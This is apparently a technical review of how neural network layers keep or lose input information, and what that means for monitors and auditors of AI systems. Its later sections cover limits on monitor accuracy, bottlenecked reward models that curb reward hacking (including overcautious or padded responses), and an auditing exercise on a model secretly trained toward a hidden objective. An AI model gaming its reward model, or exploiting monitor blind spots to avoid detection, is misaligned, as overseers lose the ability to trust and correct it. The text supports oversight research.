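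Compression predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. The nominal compression of a layer is the number of values in its input patch divided by the number of filters. But because the values in a patch are highly correlated, patches may vary in far fewer directions than they have values. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore counted the directions needed to capture 98 percent of the variance and divided that count by the number of filters. This effective compression predicted recoverability better than nominal compression in every network they analysed. For example, four layers of ResNet50 each turn 1,152 values into 128, a nominal compression of 9. Three of them had an effective compression between 6.8 and 7.6 and a recoverability between 0.38 and 0.52. The fourth had an effective compression of 3.5 and a recoverability of 0.85. Layers with an effective compression below 1 had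 a recoverability close to 1 at any depth.

Much of the loss therefore comes from the layers' width and the variety of their inputs. To measure what a layer's learned weights contribute, the researchers replaced them with random ones and fed the layer the same patches. Compared with random weights, the learned weights changed average recoverability by −0.10 to +0.04 across 13 networks (the original nine and four trained on smaller images), lowering it in ten. These changes are small because larger effects partly cancel out. When the researchers copied into a random layer only the directions that the trained filters respond to, recoverability usually rose. It fell in all 13 networks when they copied how strongly the filters weight each direction, or how often each unit is active.

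A third set of weights, trained only to make the patches reconstructible, scored higher than both the learned and the random weights in nearly every layer. Classifiers thus drop detail that layers of the same width could have kept. A designer who wants that detail to be linearly recoverable has to train the network for it, and this experiment does not test what the classifier would lose as a result.

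How well an input can be reconstructed from a layer also differs from how much information the layer keeps about it. Wider, nonlinear decoders recovered more from the layers with a real bottleneck, so the linear scores are lower bounds. And because R² counts squared error, it gives the most weight to whatever varies most, like the code in the earlier example that used its first two bits for brightness. The researchers built Gaussian models of the patches at four layers of ResNet18, for which they could compute mutual information exactly. In three of the four, the trained filters kept less information than random filters. In two of those three, the trained filters still allowed better reconstruction when there was little noise.

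### Language models keep the whole prompt

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes an activation for each token at every layer. In the usual design, the decoder-only transformer, an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. The model predicts the next token from the last token's activation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost never produce the same last-token activation. Researchers had often assumed that they could, because many steps in the computation can merge different values.

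The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and model components that are all real-analytic, which means that near any point a convergent power series describes each one exactly. Common smooth activation functions are real-analytic, but ReLU is not, because it has a kink at zero. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, with probability one, any two different prompts give different activations at the last token, which means the map from prompts to those activations is injective.

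The proof starts with two prompts s and s′. Let r(s; θ) be the last token's activation when the model has weights θ, and consider the squared distance

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. Since h is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. One choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. For instance, if the prompts first differ at an early token, the weights can make the last position copy information from that token. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide. There are finitely many possible prompts, so the collision sets for all pairs combined still have no volume.

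Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient-descent step, which is an analytic map, can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it into one with no volume. The probability of a collision therefore remains zero after any finite number of training steps. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical entries in the model's input table.

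They made about five billion pairwise comparisons among 100,000 prompts and found no collisions in any model. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and appended every possible token to each. The resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model, also contained no collisions.

The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round. The last activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can take at most 2 to the power 65,536 different values. A token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits to specify. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, which is far below the model's maximum prompt length, there are more possible prompts than activations, so some different prompts must produce the same activation. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish,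 so this does not contradict the experiments.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, studied how much rounding real prompts can withstand. If the closest two activations are a distance m apart, errors smaller than m/2 in each cannot make any pair collide. On prompts drawn from 100,000 texts, rounding the activations to 8 bits produced no collisions. Rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights and left the activations unrounded. Von Strauss also found that in longer prompts, the least sensitive pairs of activations moved less for each token that differed. So distinct prompts stay distinct, though by a margin that depends on precision and length.

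### Recovering the prompt in practice

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called SIPIT. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on candidate tokens until one produces a matching activation. It then finds each later token in the same way, using the tokens it has already recovered. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, this takes at most T × |V| trials. The algorithm uses gradients to choose promising candidates, so it usually needs far fewer.

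On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order was equally accurate but took more than an hour. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered 50 ten-token prompts perfectly after trying about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary at each position.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used gradient descent to adjust an artificial input vector until the model's activation matched the target, then looked for the nearest real tokens. On ten-token prompts, this recovered 66.9 percent exactly, and 97.5 percent with twice as many optimisation steps and 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000. SIPIT was faster and more accurate on the same kind of text, taking 0.65 seconds per token compared with about 31.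 The gradient method recovered content words almost perfectly, and most of its failures involved common function words, which have many close neighbours among the input vectors.

The slower method also lets someone check the recovered text by running the model on it and comparing the resulting activation with the original activation. The mismatch stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correct recoveries, but if any token was wrong, it was about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the prompt. Someone who has the weights can therefore detect a failed recovery without seeing the original text.

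Both methods need an activation for every position. The theorem guarantees that the last activation alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most a million trials when the activations at every position are available. A blind search using only the last activation would have to consider some 10⁹⁴ prompts. *Rep2Text* (2025) measures how much of the text a trained decoder can recover from that one activation.

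### Information that a decoder can use

Mutual information treats these two searches as equally easy, because it assumes a decoder with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced that assumption with a stated set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear ones. Each predictor f takes a representation z and gives a probability to every possible value y of the fact in question. The uncertainty that remains is the average penalty of the best allowed predictor,

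H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[z](y).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictor receives no representation and must give the same probabilities every time. The usable information is the improvement:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, usable information equals R² times the variance of the target, up to the choice of units. The layer-wise scores of Spiridonov and colleagues therefore measure usable information for a linear decoder.

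Mutual information and usable information can differ even for two coin flips. Suppose a representation records both flips exactly, and an overseer wants to know whether they match. The representation determines the answer, so it has one bit of mutual information about it. But neither flip on its own makes a match more or less likely, and a linear probe that adds up weighted evidence from each can do no better than guessing, so the information usable by that probe is zero. If the network's next layer computes whether the flips match and stores the result in one unit, the usable information rises to one bit for the same kind of probe.

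Processing a representation cannot increase its mutual information with something else, but it can increase the usable information. Encrypting a message, like reversibly scrambling a photograph, leaves its mutual information with the subject unchanged. But as Xu and colleagues point out, a reader without the computing power to break the code learns nothing from the message until someone decrypts it.

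The results for image classifiers and language models only appear to conflict, because the theorem allows any decoder while the layer-wise scores allow only a linear one. SIPIT falls between the two, since it needs the model's weights, every position and thousands of runs of the model for a single long prompt. It also recovers only the text of the prompt, which an overseer usually has already.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on a language model, missing information is not the reason. This is correct for any fact that the prompt determines, but it is of little help to an overseer. Suppose the prompt contains a long program and the overseer wants to know whether it has a particular security flaw. The activation determines the program, and therefore the answer, but an overseer who recovers the program from the activation still has to check it for the flaw.

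Activations are determined by the prompt and the weights, so they give an overseer who has both no further information, in Shannon's sense, about any fact. But they can supply the results of computation that the model has already done. If the model has worked out that the program is flawed and a simple probe can read this from an activation, the overseer gains a great deal of usable information beyond the prompt.

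How much an overseer gains depends on which decoders are allowed. A very weak decoder may miss what the model has worked out, while a very strong one may recover the program and find the flaw itself, in which case its success doesn't show whether the model had detected it. Restricting the decoder also makes the measurement more reliable. Xu and colleagues prove that for simple sets of predictors, the error of an estimate from n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even in high dimensions, where estimates of mutual information tend to fail.

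Apart from what is lost to rounding, a language model's activations already contain every fact that the prompt determines. Training the model to keep a chosen fact decodable changes how the activations encode that fact, without adding information. If this makes the model less capable, it must be because the more readable form takes up weights, training steps or numerical precision.

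## What an overseer loses when only task information survives

A language model's activations preserve its prompt, but image classifiers lose detail in their narrow layers, and a network trained to keep only the information its task requires would lose more. The best argument for making representations reconstructible is that a tool that reads only one layer can't recover information that layer has lost.

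### A limit on every monitor

Let S be a yes-or-no fact that the overseer wants to know about an input X, such as whether someone has doctored a photograph. The network computes Z from X, and a monitor that sees only Z produces a guess Ŝ. Each step uses only the result of the one before, so the variables form a chain, S → X → Z → Ŝ. For any such chain, the data processing inequality holds:

I(S;Ŝ) ≤ I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X).

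This follows from the split already used for the label Y in the information bottleneck, with S in its place: I(S;X) = I(S;Z) + I(S;X|Z). The last term cannot be negative, so I(S;Z) is at most I(S;X). The same argument applies to the step from Z to the guess.

Fano's inequality converts missing information into mistakes. Let P be the probability that the guess is wrong, and let h(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P. For a yes-or-no fact,

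h(P) ≥ H(S) − I(S;Z).

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about S that remains after seeing Z. It cannot exceed h(P), because someone who has the guess can work out S by learning whether the guess was wrong.

If S is a fair coin flip, H(S) is one bit. If Z carries 0.1 bit about S, h(P) must be at least 0.9, so even the best possible monitor has an error rate P of at least 0.316.

| Bits that Z carries about S | Lowest possible error |
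|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% |

The error can also be higher than this minimum. Suppose Z reveals S in one case in ten and is blank in the rest. It again carries 0.1 bit, but the monitor has to guess at random in the blank cases, so it errs in 45 percent of all cases. An overseer might still prefer this representation, because it would know which answers to trust.

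Average error is a poor measure when S is rare. If S is true in 1 percent of cases, a monitor that always answers no is wrong only 1 percent of the time, yet it misses every case where S is true. But if Z carries no information about S, any monitor that uses only Z will raise the alarm at the same rate whether S is true or false.

These limits apply equally to probes, sparse codes and written explanations computed from Z alone. A reader of limited power can extract only the usable part of the information in Z. In the ten-coin example, if the representation holds only the one-bit answer, every monitor can only guess the overseer's flip.

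### Facts that survive as uncertainty

When the input determines the answer, a task-minimal representation loses every fact that is independent of the answer. Otherwise, such a fact can remain if it affects how certain the answer is.

Suppose half of all photographs are sharp enough to show the animal, and the other half are so blurred that a cat and a dog are equally likely. Let S be whether the photograph is blurred. Cats and dogs are equally common in both halves, so S has no mutual information with the label. But a network that minimises the usual task loss must give "cat" a probability of 100 percent when the photograph is a sharp one of a cat, and 50 percent when it is blurred. Its representation therefore needs three values, for "cat", "dog" and "can't tell". The third occurs exactly when the photograph is blurred, so a monitor can read S without error.

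This agrees with Achille and Soatto's bound on nuisances. The three-valued representation holds 1.5 bits about the photograph, and the photograph holds 0.5 bits about the label. The bound therefore allows the representation to hold at most 1 bit about a nuisance, which is how much it holds about the blur.

More generally, a task-minimal representation merges two inputs exactly when they imply the same probabilities for the label. A blurred photograph of an animal and a sharp one of an animal behind a curtain might both become "can't tell", and the monitor could then detect that the network was unsure but not why. If the task requires only the more likely label, not its probability, the network can assign blurred pictures to either label, and S may vanish.

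### Recognising unfamiliar images

An overseer often needs to know whether an input resembles the data a network was trained on. A classifier trained only on slides of colon tissue does not need to represent that its inputs are tissue slides. Given a handwritten digit, it may label the digit as a type of tissue with high confidence.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a version of this for an idealised network. They divide an image into class features, which determine its label, and domain features, which identify the kind of image, such as a tissue slide. They prove that the representation has no mutual information with the domain features if it is sufficient for the label and minimises the information bottleneck loss. The theorem also assumes that class and domain features are statistically independent and that class features alone determine the label.

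The proof compares all the sufficient representations a deterministic encoder could produce. They all contain the same information about the label, so the one with the smallest entropy H(Z) has the lowest loss. Anything Z stores about the domain either raises that entropy or displaces information about the label.

Requiring the class features to determine the label rules out the exception for blur. The assumption of full compression is less realistic, since ordinary training does not explicitly penalise extra information and networks often keep some. The theorem also covers only the training images, which all come from one domain, whereas the experiments measured how the network responds to images from other domains.

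Yang and colleagues used 11 narrow datasets, including butterflies, satellite images, colon tissue and yoga poses. For each, they withheld a third of the classes, trained classifiers on the rest, and tested whether various detectors could tell familiar images from images of the withheld classes and from images in other domains, such as digits, house numbers and everyday photographs. The score is a false-positive rate, measured with the detector set to recognise 95 percent of one group. It is the percentage of the other group that the detector wrongly assigns to the first. A perfect detector scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 95.

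The results below are averages over ten datasets and cover three kinds of detector. The first uses the classifier's confidence in its top answer. The second, a nearest-neighbour detector, measures how far an image's features lie from those of the closest training images. The third uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from typical features, allowing for how much each direction normally varies. DINOv2 and ResNet50 are image networks pretrained on large, varied collections.

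| Network and detector | Withheld classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 before fine-tuning, nearest neighbours | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| DINOv2 after fine-tuning, nearest neighbours | 61.9 | 25.4 |
| ResNet50 after fine-tuning, confidence | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| ResNet50 after fine-tuning, Mahalanobis | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| ResNet50 after fine-tuning, nearest neighbours | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| The same, with a DINOv2 filter in front | 64.3 | 2.5 |

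The first two rows compare the same network, with the same kind of detector, before and after training on the narrow task. Training made unknown classes within the domain easier to detect but made images from outside it much harder to detect. This is good evidence that task training can remove, or at least obscure, information an overseer would want.

But "collapse" is too strong a word, because the features still contained a good deal of information about the domain that the confidence score did not reflect. On colon tissue, the ResNet50's confidence had a false-positive rate of 53.0 percent for other domains, while the Mahalanobis distance, computed from the same network's features, had a rate of 12.5 percent. On kidney tissue, the rates were 76.6 and 3.8 percent. As with a failed probe, a detector's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that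 they did not measure the mutual information directly.

Their remedy is the filter in the last row. A frozen copy of DINOv2 measures how far a new image lies from the training images and rejects it if it is farther away than 99 percent of them are. Images that pass go to the detector built on the classifier. The filter worked poorly on a dataset of rocks, where the false-positive rate was still 52.5 percent with nearest neighbours. The rock photographs were unusually varied (one seems to show a marble countertop), which made the threshold too loose.

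The filter leaves the classifier unchanged, so it reduces capability only by rejecting roughly 1 percent of ordinary images. For the same reason, its results don't show whether making the classifier itself retain more information would work. Yang and colleagues argue that extra training losses cannot guarantee a solution, but they tested a contrastive method that still learns from the class labels, not a reconstruction loss.

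### Different pictures with the same output

The unfamiliar images in those experiments were ordinary pictures from other collections. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had shown several years earlier, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, that someone trying to mislead a classifier can do much more than show it such pictures. They built an ImageNet classifier in which every step is invertible, so its final list of numbers determines the image exactly. A thousand of those numbers are the class scores, and the classifier does not use the rest.

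To construct a misleading picture, Jacobsen and colleagues joined the class scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all thousand classes. Almost any visible content could be combined with any output. They call this excessive invariance because the output stays the same when the class a person would see changes.

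The network was a competent classifier, with an error rate of 29.5 percent, between those of the standard networks VGG19 and ResNet18. A gradient-based search also produced such pictures, with approximately matching scores, for ResNet152, which is not invertible. In a synthetic task, another invertible network learned to tell which of two spheres a point lay on with 100 percent accuracy, but the researchers could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

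They blame the standard task loss. Write Z_s for the class scores and Z_n for the ignored numbers. Because the network is invertible, the information about the label splits into

I(X;Y) = I(Z_s;Y) + I(Z_n;Y|Z_s).

Ordinary training increases the first term, but on normal images a few highly predictive features may be enough to do that. Training then doesn't force the network to base its scores on the other clues to the class, and those clues remain in Z_n. The proposed remedy trains a second classifier to predict the label from Z_n, while training the main network to make that prediction fail. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that if this removes all label information from Z_n, the scores keep everything the original images revealed about the label, even on manipulated images. The proof holds only for some manipulations. For example, they must not make Z_n more informative about the label.

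The input picture could be perfectly reconstructed from this classifier's last layer, but the network did not use all of that information, and its output was wrong. An overseer who decoded the whole layer would have seen that the picture did not match the output, but looking at the original picture would have shown the same thing. The remedy changes which part of the layer affects the answer, without adding information to it.

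### Reward models that discard on purpose

In some systems, discarding information is meant to improve safety. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores its responses. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. It can pick up cues that merely accompany human approval, such as length, and the language model may then learn to write padded answers that score well, a form of reward hacking.

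Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, inserted an information bottleneck just before the score. Here X is the pair of responses, Y is the human choice between them and Z is the compressed representation. The training objective is to maximise

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y).

The penalised term is the information in Z about the responses that the human choice doesn't account for. It equals I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), so the full objective is the ordinary bottleneck objective with different weights. Since neither term can be computed exactly, the encoder adds Gaussian noise to Z, and training penalises the resulting distribution for departing from a fixed Gaussian.

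In a simulation, a large fixed reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller reward models learned from its rankings. When a language model trained against an ordinary small reward model, the small model's scores kept rising while the large model's scores eventually fell. When the small reward model had the bottleneck, both sets of scores kept rising, even when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25 percent of the rankings.

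The compressed representation can also make hacking easier to detect. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used GPT-4 to identify hacked responses, which were overcautious, off the point or repetitive. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, these responses had unusually large Mahalanobis distances, in the compressed representation, from the responses the models gave before reinforcement learning. In an ordinary reward model's representation, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking, although this comparison rests on a two-dimensional plot and is weaker evidence than the distances. It still suggests that an overseer looking for one kind of problem may be better off when irrelevant variation is gone.

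A bottleneck cannot be relied on to remove every misleading cue. If people chose the longer response more often, length carries information about their choice, and the objective rewards keeping it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore penalise information about specific attributes b, namely length, flattery and format. Their argument uses the data processing inequality:

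I(predicted preference; b) ≤ I(H;b),

where H is the reward model's last hidden layer for the two responses. If H carries no information about length, the predicted preference cannot depend on it. By the same inequality, no monitor that reads only H can recover the length. That does no harm, because anyone can count the words, but a monitor meant to detect flattery would need to read the response or an earlier layer. The protection is also only as good as the auxiliary network that estimates how much information about b remains in H.

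General compression can weaken useful features along with misleading ones. In *Compression at a Cost* (2026), Liu and Shukla studied reward models built from safety-oriented preference data. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations immediately before and after the bottleneck and tracked which features survived under different penalties. The spurious features disappeared completely, but features relevant to safety also became weaker. A feature that a sparse autoencoder no longer finds may still be present in another form, so the finding of complete disappearance depends partly on the measuring tool.

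Liu and Shukla also found that standard reward models had a higher mean score on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, than the best bottlenecked version. Miao and colleagues reported the opposite in 2025, when their bottleneck improved RewardBench accuracy by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points in all four models. The training data may explain the difference, since Miao and colleagues trained on preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness, while Liu and Shukla describe their bottlenecked models as specialised safety auditors that had become worse at judging general preferences.

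Distinctions can also shrink without a bottleneck. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that in one reward model, based on Llama, fine-tuning on a narrow set of preferences reduced the angle between the activations for sound and harmful responses from 27.6 to 3.5 degrees at the last token, where the model computes its score. Even training it to prefer politeness had this effect. In activations averaged over all positions, the angle shrank by at most 8.5 degrees. A small angle makes the two kinds of response harder to separate, though it doesn't prove that the information is gone. An overseer of that model would do better to read activations from the whole response than from the final token alone.

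### When the overseer has the input

One objection is that an overseer can usually read the input. For any fact S about the input, X carries at least as much information about S as Z does, by the data processing inequality. Anyone who wants to know whether there was a sofa can look at the photograph. The DINOv2 filter succeeds in the same way, because it uses the image itself instead of the classifier's features. If the input is available, forcing the classifier to retain information about the sofa risks its performance to keep something the overseer already has.

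But the input doesn't show what the model detected or inferred. Suppose a model approves a loan application that contains a forged payslip. An auditor who later finds the forgery will want to know whether the model failed to detect it or detected it and approved the loan anyway. The application is the same in both cases, and if the layer under inspection keeps only the decision, that layer is the same too, so the auditor can't use either to tell which happened.

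To settle the question, the auditor needs to read the model's own conclusion, if it reached one. Reconstructing the payslip would not be enough either, just as recovering a program from an activation does not show whether the model noticed the program's flaw. With the weights and the application, the auditor can rerun the model and look for its conclusion in earlier layers, where it may survive even if the last layer has dropped it. The information missing from a task-minimal layer is therefore a greater loss when that layer is the only one on record.

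The input also doesn't reveal what a model has learned to aim for. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an exercise in which researchers secretly trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would rate highly, even when the ratings were flawed. Three of the four teams that investigated the model uncovered this objective. The exercise didn't compare models that retained more or less of their input, so it doesn't show that retention would have helped the teams.

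Sometimes the overseer doesn't have the input. A camera might send a server only the compressed code that a task needs and delete the picture. Fano's bound then applies to the overseer in full, and any fact missing from the code is permanently lost.

In other cases the input exists but is too long to check. If an agent reads thousands of pages during a task, the overseer may have all of them and still depend on what the agent extracted. Developers may also want the agent's written reasoning to be short. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning that leads to the right answer and penalises the information content of that reasoning, so the model gets no reward for mentioning facts that the answer doesn't require.

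The input may also be the output of an earlier system, in which case losses accumulate. Suppose three models summarise a report in turn, each working only from the previous summary, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reversing a particular yes-or-no fact. The first summary is wrong about the fact 10 percent of the time, the second 18 percent and the third 24 percent. If the fact is equally likely to be true or false, an overseer who has only the third summary cannot get the error rate below 24 percent. The overseer could avoid these errors by checking the original report, if someone has kept it. When a model reasons by feeding its own vectors back in, an overseer cannot read the input to each later step without a decoder.

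## What input reconstruction does to performance in vision and control

Training a model to rebuild its input would prevent many of these losses, but it also makes the model learn whatever else the input contains. Researchers have compared models trained with and without reconstruction on photographs, hospital records and simulated robots. Reconstruction improved performance in some experiments, while in others the model learned almost nothing useful for its task. The result depends largely on how much of the input is irrelevant to the task and whether the model has enough capacity to represent the irrelevant parts too.

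### Which details a reconstruction loss teaches first

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, examined which parts of a picture a reconstruction loss rewards. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. In photographs, the leading directions mostly capture broad areas of light and colour, and the trailing ones capture edges and texture.

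They made two filtered copies of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The first kept only the leading directions that account for 90 percent of the variance in pixel values, and the second kept only the trailing directions that account for 20 percent. A classifier trained and tested on the first copy was 45 percent accurate, compared with 55 percent for one trained and tested on the second. A few directions hold most of the variance in natural images, so the second copy kept far more directions, and a single trailing direction is not necessarily more informative than a leading one. Still, because squared error depends on variance, the part of the picture that mattered less to squared error was more useful for classification. Similarly, in the earlier example of two Gaussian quantities, reverse water-filling allocated the first two bits to brightness and none to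 the marking that separates two breeds.

Autoencoders also learn the features useful for classification last. Balestriero and LeCun tracked the reconstruction error in each direction during training and found that autoencoders learned the trailing directions, which hold those features, exponentially more slowly than the leading ones. An autoencoder can therefore produce good-looking reconstructions long before its representation is much use to a classifier.

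How much reconstruction conflicts with classification depends on the images. Balestriero and LeCun analysed the combined objective from the cat-and-dog example with a linear encoder, decoder and classifier, using squared error for both losses. If the representation has K numbers, the weight λ on reconstruction matters unless the K directions that best explain the images also best explain the labels. On images without backgrounds, the two goals were nearly aligned even when K was 20 percent of the number of pixel values. On TinyImageNet, alignment rose only in proportion to K and was complete only when the representation was as large as the image. Backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution all made the conflict worse.

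A larger representation can support both reconstruction and classification, though training for reconstruction alone may not be enough to achieve this. In another experiment, Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one autoencoder in each pair. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from about 50 percent to almost 90 percent. Adding the classification loss did not make the reconstructions worse. They did not include a classifier trained without a decoder, so the experiment doesn't show whether reconstruction made classification worse.

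### Noise, masking and spare capacity

A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and has to rebuild the clean original. Balestriero and LeCun prove that in the linear case, adding Gaussian noise does nothing to help a later task. The noise adds the same variance σ² to every direction, and the encoder then ranks a direction of variance v by

v² / (v + σ²).

This score still increases with v, so the encoder keeps the same directions as before. For example, with σ² = 3, a direction of variance 16 scores 13.5 and a direction of variance 1 scores 0.25.

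Hiding parts of an image can change the ranking because it alters the correlations between pixels. Masked autoencoders, which rebuild hidden patches from visible ones, have made reconstruction much more competitive. Balestriero and LeCun report that masking raises their accuracy on ImageNet from about 50 to 74 percent, although accuracy is still rising after 1,600 passes through the data. The best mask depends on the dataset. In the linear analysis, masking helped on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, but hiding anything larger than single pixels hurt on a set of Arabic digits, where reconstruction and classification were already well aligned.

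LeCun instead advocates the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the network's own representation of a hidden part of the input, or of the next moment, rather than the pixels. Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, compared the two approaches on a simulated system. At each step, the models received 20 numbers that mixed four signal variables with four distractors, and compressed them into four numbers. Once the distractors were strong, a linear probe could recover almost none of the signal from a standard autoencoder's code, but still much of it from the JEPA's.

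But PCA showed that the signal was still easy to find. Under strong noise, the first four components held the distractors and the next four held the signal, more accurately than the JEPA did. The autoencoder had failed because its code had only four numbers, and it used them for whatever varied most. Potapov and colleagues then built an autoencoder with a longer code, all of it used to reconstruct the input, and a learned gate that selected the four most predictable numbers. It matched or outperformed the JEPA, with a minor problem when there were no distractors. This shows that reconstruction need not hide the signal, but the method may not work on photographs, because the system tested was linear and the researchers knew that there were four signal variables to select.

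### Adding reconstruction to another objective

*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) notes that predicting pixels typically yields less abstract features than joint-embedding methods do. It adds that some newer systems combine the two approaches, bringing back patch reconstruction to improve dense prediction, in which a model makes a prediction for every part of an image.

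The clearest comparison uses intensive-care records. In *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction*, Krähenmann, Agostini and colleagues (2026) trained one encoder design in three ways. The first version learned to reconstruct a hidden 75 percent of a patient's recorded measurements from the rest. The second learned to predict the representation of the patient's whole stay from a window of 12, 24 or 48 hours. The third did both. They tested each version on eight combinations of dataset and task, covering death in hospital, length of stay and diagnosis.

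The score is the AUROC, the percent chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 50. Linear probing trains only a linear classifier on top of a frozen encoder, while fine-tuning also trains the encoder on the labels.

| Training objective | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction alone | 80.4 | 82.8 |
| Latent prediction alone | 80.0 | 82.3 |
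| Both | 82.1 | 83.7 |

The gain of 1.7 points over reconstruction alone is well above the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.2 to 0.3. With linear probing on the two datasets that recorded whole stays, latent prediction was better for length of stay, by 0.9 and 1.6 points, while reconstruction was better for death and diagnosis, by 0.5 to 2.0 points. Krähenmann and colleagues suggest that predicting death and diagnosis depends more on individual measurements. Most of the detail in a medical record may be relevant to some diagnosis, unlike the detail in a photograph with a busy background.

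All three versions trained on the same records for the same number of passes, and the researchers tuned the learning rate for each. The combined version does more computation per pass, but every version had converged by the end. The combined version's advantage over reconstruction alone disappeared both when linear probes were trained on only 1 percent of the labels and after fine-tuning on the largest dataset.

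*PixelBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much lighter form of reconstruction in models that handle both images and text. The model writes out a coarse copy of the picture as text, using a palette of up to eight colours and a grid of numbers that assigns a colour to each pixel. A 16 × 16 copy takes at most 960 bits and a 32 × 32 copy about 3,300, comparable to the 1,350 bits per picture in the compressed CLIP code described earlier.

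Adding 2,000 of these examples to 500,000 ordinary ones raised Molmo2-4B's average score on 16 visual benchmarks from 54.1 to 54.6 percent. The score rose in three of four paired runs and fell by 0.1 points in the other. The largest gains were on tests of geometry and counting, and no benchmark fell by more than 0.1 points on average. These examples also contained written descriptions of the images, which may account for some of the gain. Three sizes of another model, Qwen3-VL, were trained with extra examples that contained only the palette and grid, and their average scores rose by 1.6 to 3.7 points. The control models received nothing in place of the extra examples, so even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reconstruction, but it gives no sign that reconstruction hurts performance.

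### How Dreamer's decoder shapes its state

A world model predicts how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions, so that the agent can practise or plan without acting. Dreamer is a widely used system for learning world models from images. DreamerV3, the version in most of the studies below, goes through these steps at each moment t:

1. A sequence model combines the previous memory, the previous state and the last action into a new memory, h_t.
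2. A dynamics predictor guesses the new state from h_t alone, without looking at the new image.
3. An encoder uses both h_t and the new image x_t to produce the actual state, z_t.
4. A decoder redraws x_t from h_t and z_t, while smaller predictors estimate the reward and whether the episode will continue.

Dreamer repeats the first two steps without new images to produce a series of imagined future states. Its policy, the rule that chooses actions, learns from these states and their predicted rewards, without using the decoder's pictures.

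The decoder nevertheless determines much of what the states contain. Its loss is −ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t), which is high when the decoder assigns the real image a low probability. Training uses this loss to adjust the encoder and the sequence model too, so that h_t and z_t contain more of the information that helps the decoder reconstruct the image. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 pixel values. If a robot covers 5 percent of the image, only about 600 of those values describe the robot, and the reward is a single number.

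The loss also has an opposing term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution for z_t and the dynamics predictor's, which penalises the encoder for adding anything the predictor could not predict. On average, this divergence is at least as large as the information z_t adds about the new image beyond what h_t already holds, so it acts as a penalty on the rate. Dreamer applies this penalty only above 1 nat per step. Together, the two terms resemble a rate-distortion objective with pixel errors as the distortion.

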